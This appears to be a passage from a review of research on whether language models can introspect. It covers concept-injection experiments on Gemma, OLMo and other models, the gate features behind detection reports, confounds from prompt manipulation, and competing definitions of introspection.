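Macar and colleagues used transcoders to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. When there is no injection, certain features in the later layers, which they call gate features, push the model to answer "No" when asked about injected thoughts. An injected concept activates a very large number of other features, called evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. The evidence carriers suppress the gate features, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

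In one set of trials, the model reported the injection 39.5% of the time. When the researchers reset the main gate features to their normal values without removing the injection, the rate fell to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model report one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore control much of whether the model reports an injection, but they matter less for naming the concept. When the researchers wrote the "yes" for the model and asked only for the concept, resetting the gates lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports the view that detection and naming are largely separate.

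They also tested whether some vectors just happen to point in a "yes" direction. Suppose the model said yes whenever a weighted sum w · v of the injected vector v passed a positive threshold. For any two concept vectors A and B,

w · (A − B) = −w · (B − A)

so at most one of the two differences could trigger a yes. But among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. A single direction cannot explain that, although it may contribute.

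Later training seems to create the gates. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B could first tell the two cases apart after it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Rubin and colleagues' result with an OLMo base model seems to conflict with this, but they asked their question in a way that assumed there was an injection. A base model may carry information about an injection and still not reliably say no when there wasn't one.

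Training can also hide the ability, since developers often teach models to deny having thoughts. With a weaker injection, Gemma detected it in 10.8% of cases. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

Zou and colleagues found a similar split between the roles of attention heads. In each of their three models, a group of 32 heads influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two later heads help select which. They replaced the group's outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the later heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. The models then named the later heads' position 38–40% of the time and the group's position 3–5% of the time. Macar and colleagues had found that no individual attention head mattered much for detection in Gemma.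 The two findings are compatible because a group of heads can matter even if no single head does, and because reporting a position requires attention to move information between tokens.

### Strange prompts and strange activations

In the original experiment, "somebody changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated them by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, but the activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed the ordinary test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer, the models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from changed activations. Their reports seem to reflect a general sensitivity to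 anything irregular.

This is good evidence that these two models do not recognise tampering as such, but weaker evidence against introspection. A prompt about an obsession with sushi also changes the model's activations, so a model that reports an unusual thought may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. People also forget where they got an idea. Singh and colleagues accept that genuine monitoring of internal states might not reveal where those states came from, and they conclude only that passing the original test does not establish introspection.

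### What makes a report introspective

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose an undemanding standard. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. One of their examples is a model that correctly infers its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. One objection is that this definition counts a model as introspecting even when it learns about itself by reading its own output, which anyone else could do too. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, instead test whether a model's answers predict its own word probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers do. The models they tested did not meet this standard.

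Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, without the information passing through the model's own output. He also requires the model to represent the state *as* its own. Suppose researchers activate the concept "love" in a model and ask what it is thinking about. The model could answer "I am thinking about love" simply because the intervention made it more likely to say "love". *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes a general version of this problem, in which an intervention produces a true report without going through the state it describes. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because making the word "love" more likely doesn't directly produce a "yes". But Lindsey acknowledges that a "yes" is only indirect evidence that the model represents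 the state as its own.

Singh and colleagues think causal dependence is far too weak a test for introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation passed a threshold. Its reports would depend on its internal state, but few people would say it introspects. They want evidence that a model represents something about its own processing and uses that information, for example to express less confidence in an answer. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change, does not rely on the model's output, and does more than translate the change into words.

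Several models introspect a little by the weaker standards, but the mechanism in Gemma does not settle whether that model meets the stricter one. Some of its evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections. Together, these detectors might represent "my processing is abnormal", or they might be a more elaborate version of the threshold program. It would help to know whether the gates affect anything besides answers about injected thoughts.

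These experiments measure whether a model's words carry information about a change in its activations, not whether the model is conscious. The threshold program could pass such a test without having any experiences. Lindsey says that his results do not directly address subjective experience. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, likewise describes the ability to report an intervention as a matter of information flow, not consciousness.

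### Planted states and ordinary ones

People mostly want a model to report states that nobody planted, such as its reasons for an answer, but there is less evidence about these reports. Inc. Russia describes later work at Anthropic on a set of internal patterns called J-space, each linked to how likely the model is to say a particular word now or later. When researchers asked Claude what it was thinking about, its answer matched the contents of J-space, and swapping the patterns changed the answer, which shows that the reports depend on those patterns. But the researchers chose the patterns by their connection to words the model might say, so the answers could be much like the "love" example.

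Experiments have settled that Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B can report the position of some planted concepts well above chance, and that an injected concept can make Gemma 3 27B report an unusual thought by suppressing features that would otherwise make it answer no. There is good evidence that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1's reports sometimes depend on planted states, but it comes from the company that made the models, and nobody has published the mechanism. Experiments have not settled whether any of these models recognises the concept it names or can accurately report the states behind its ordinary answers.
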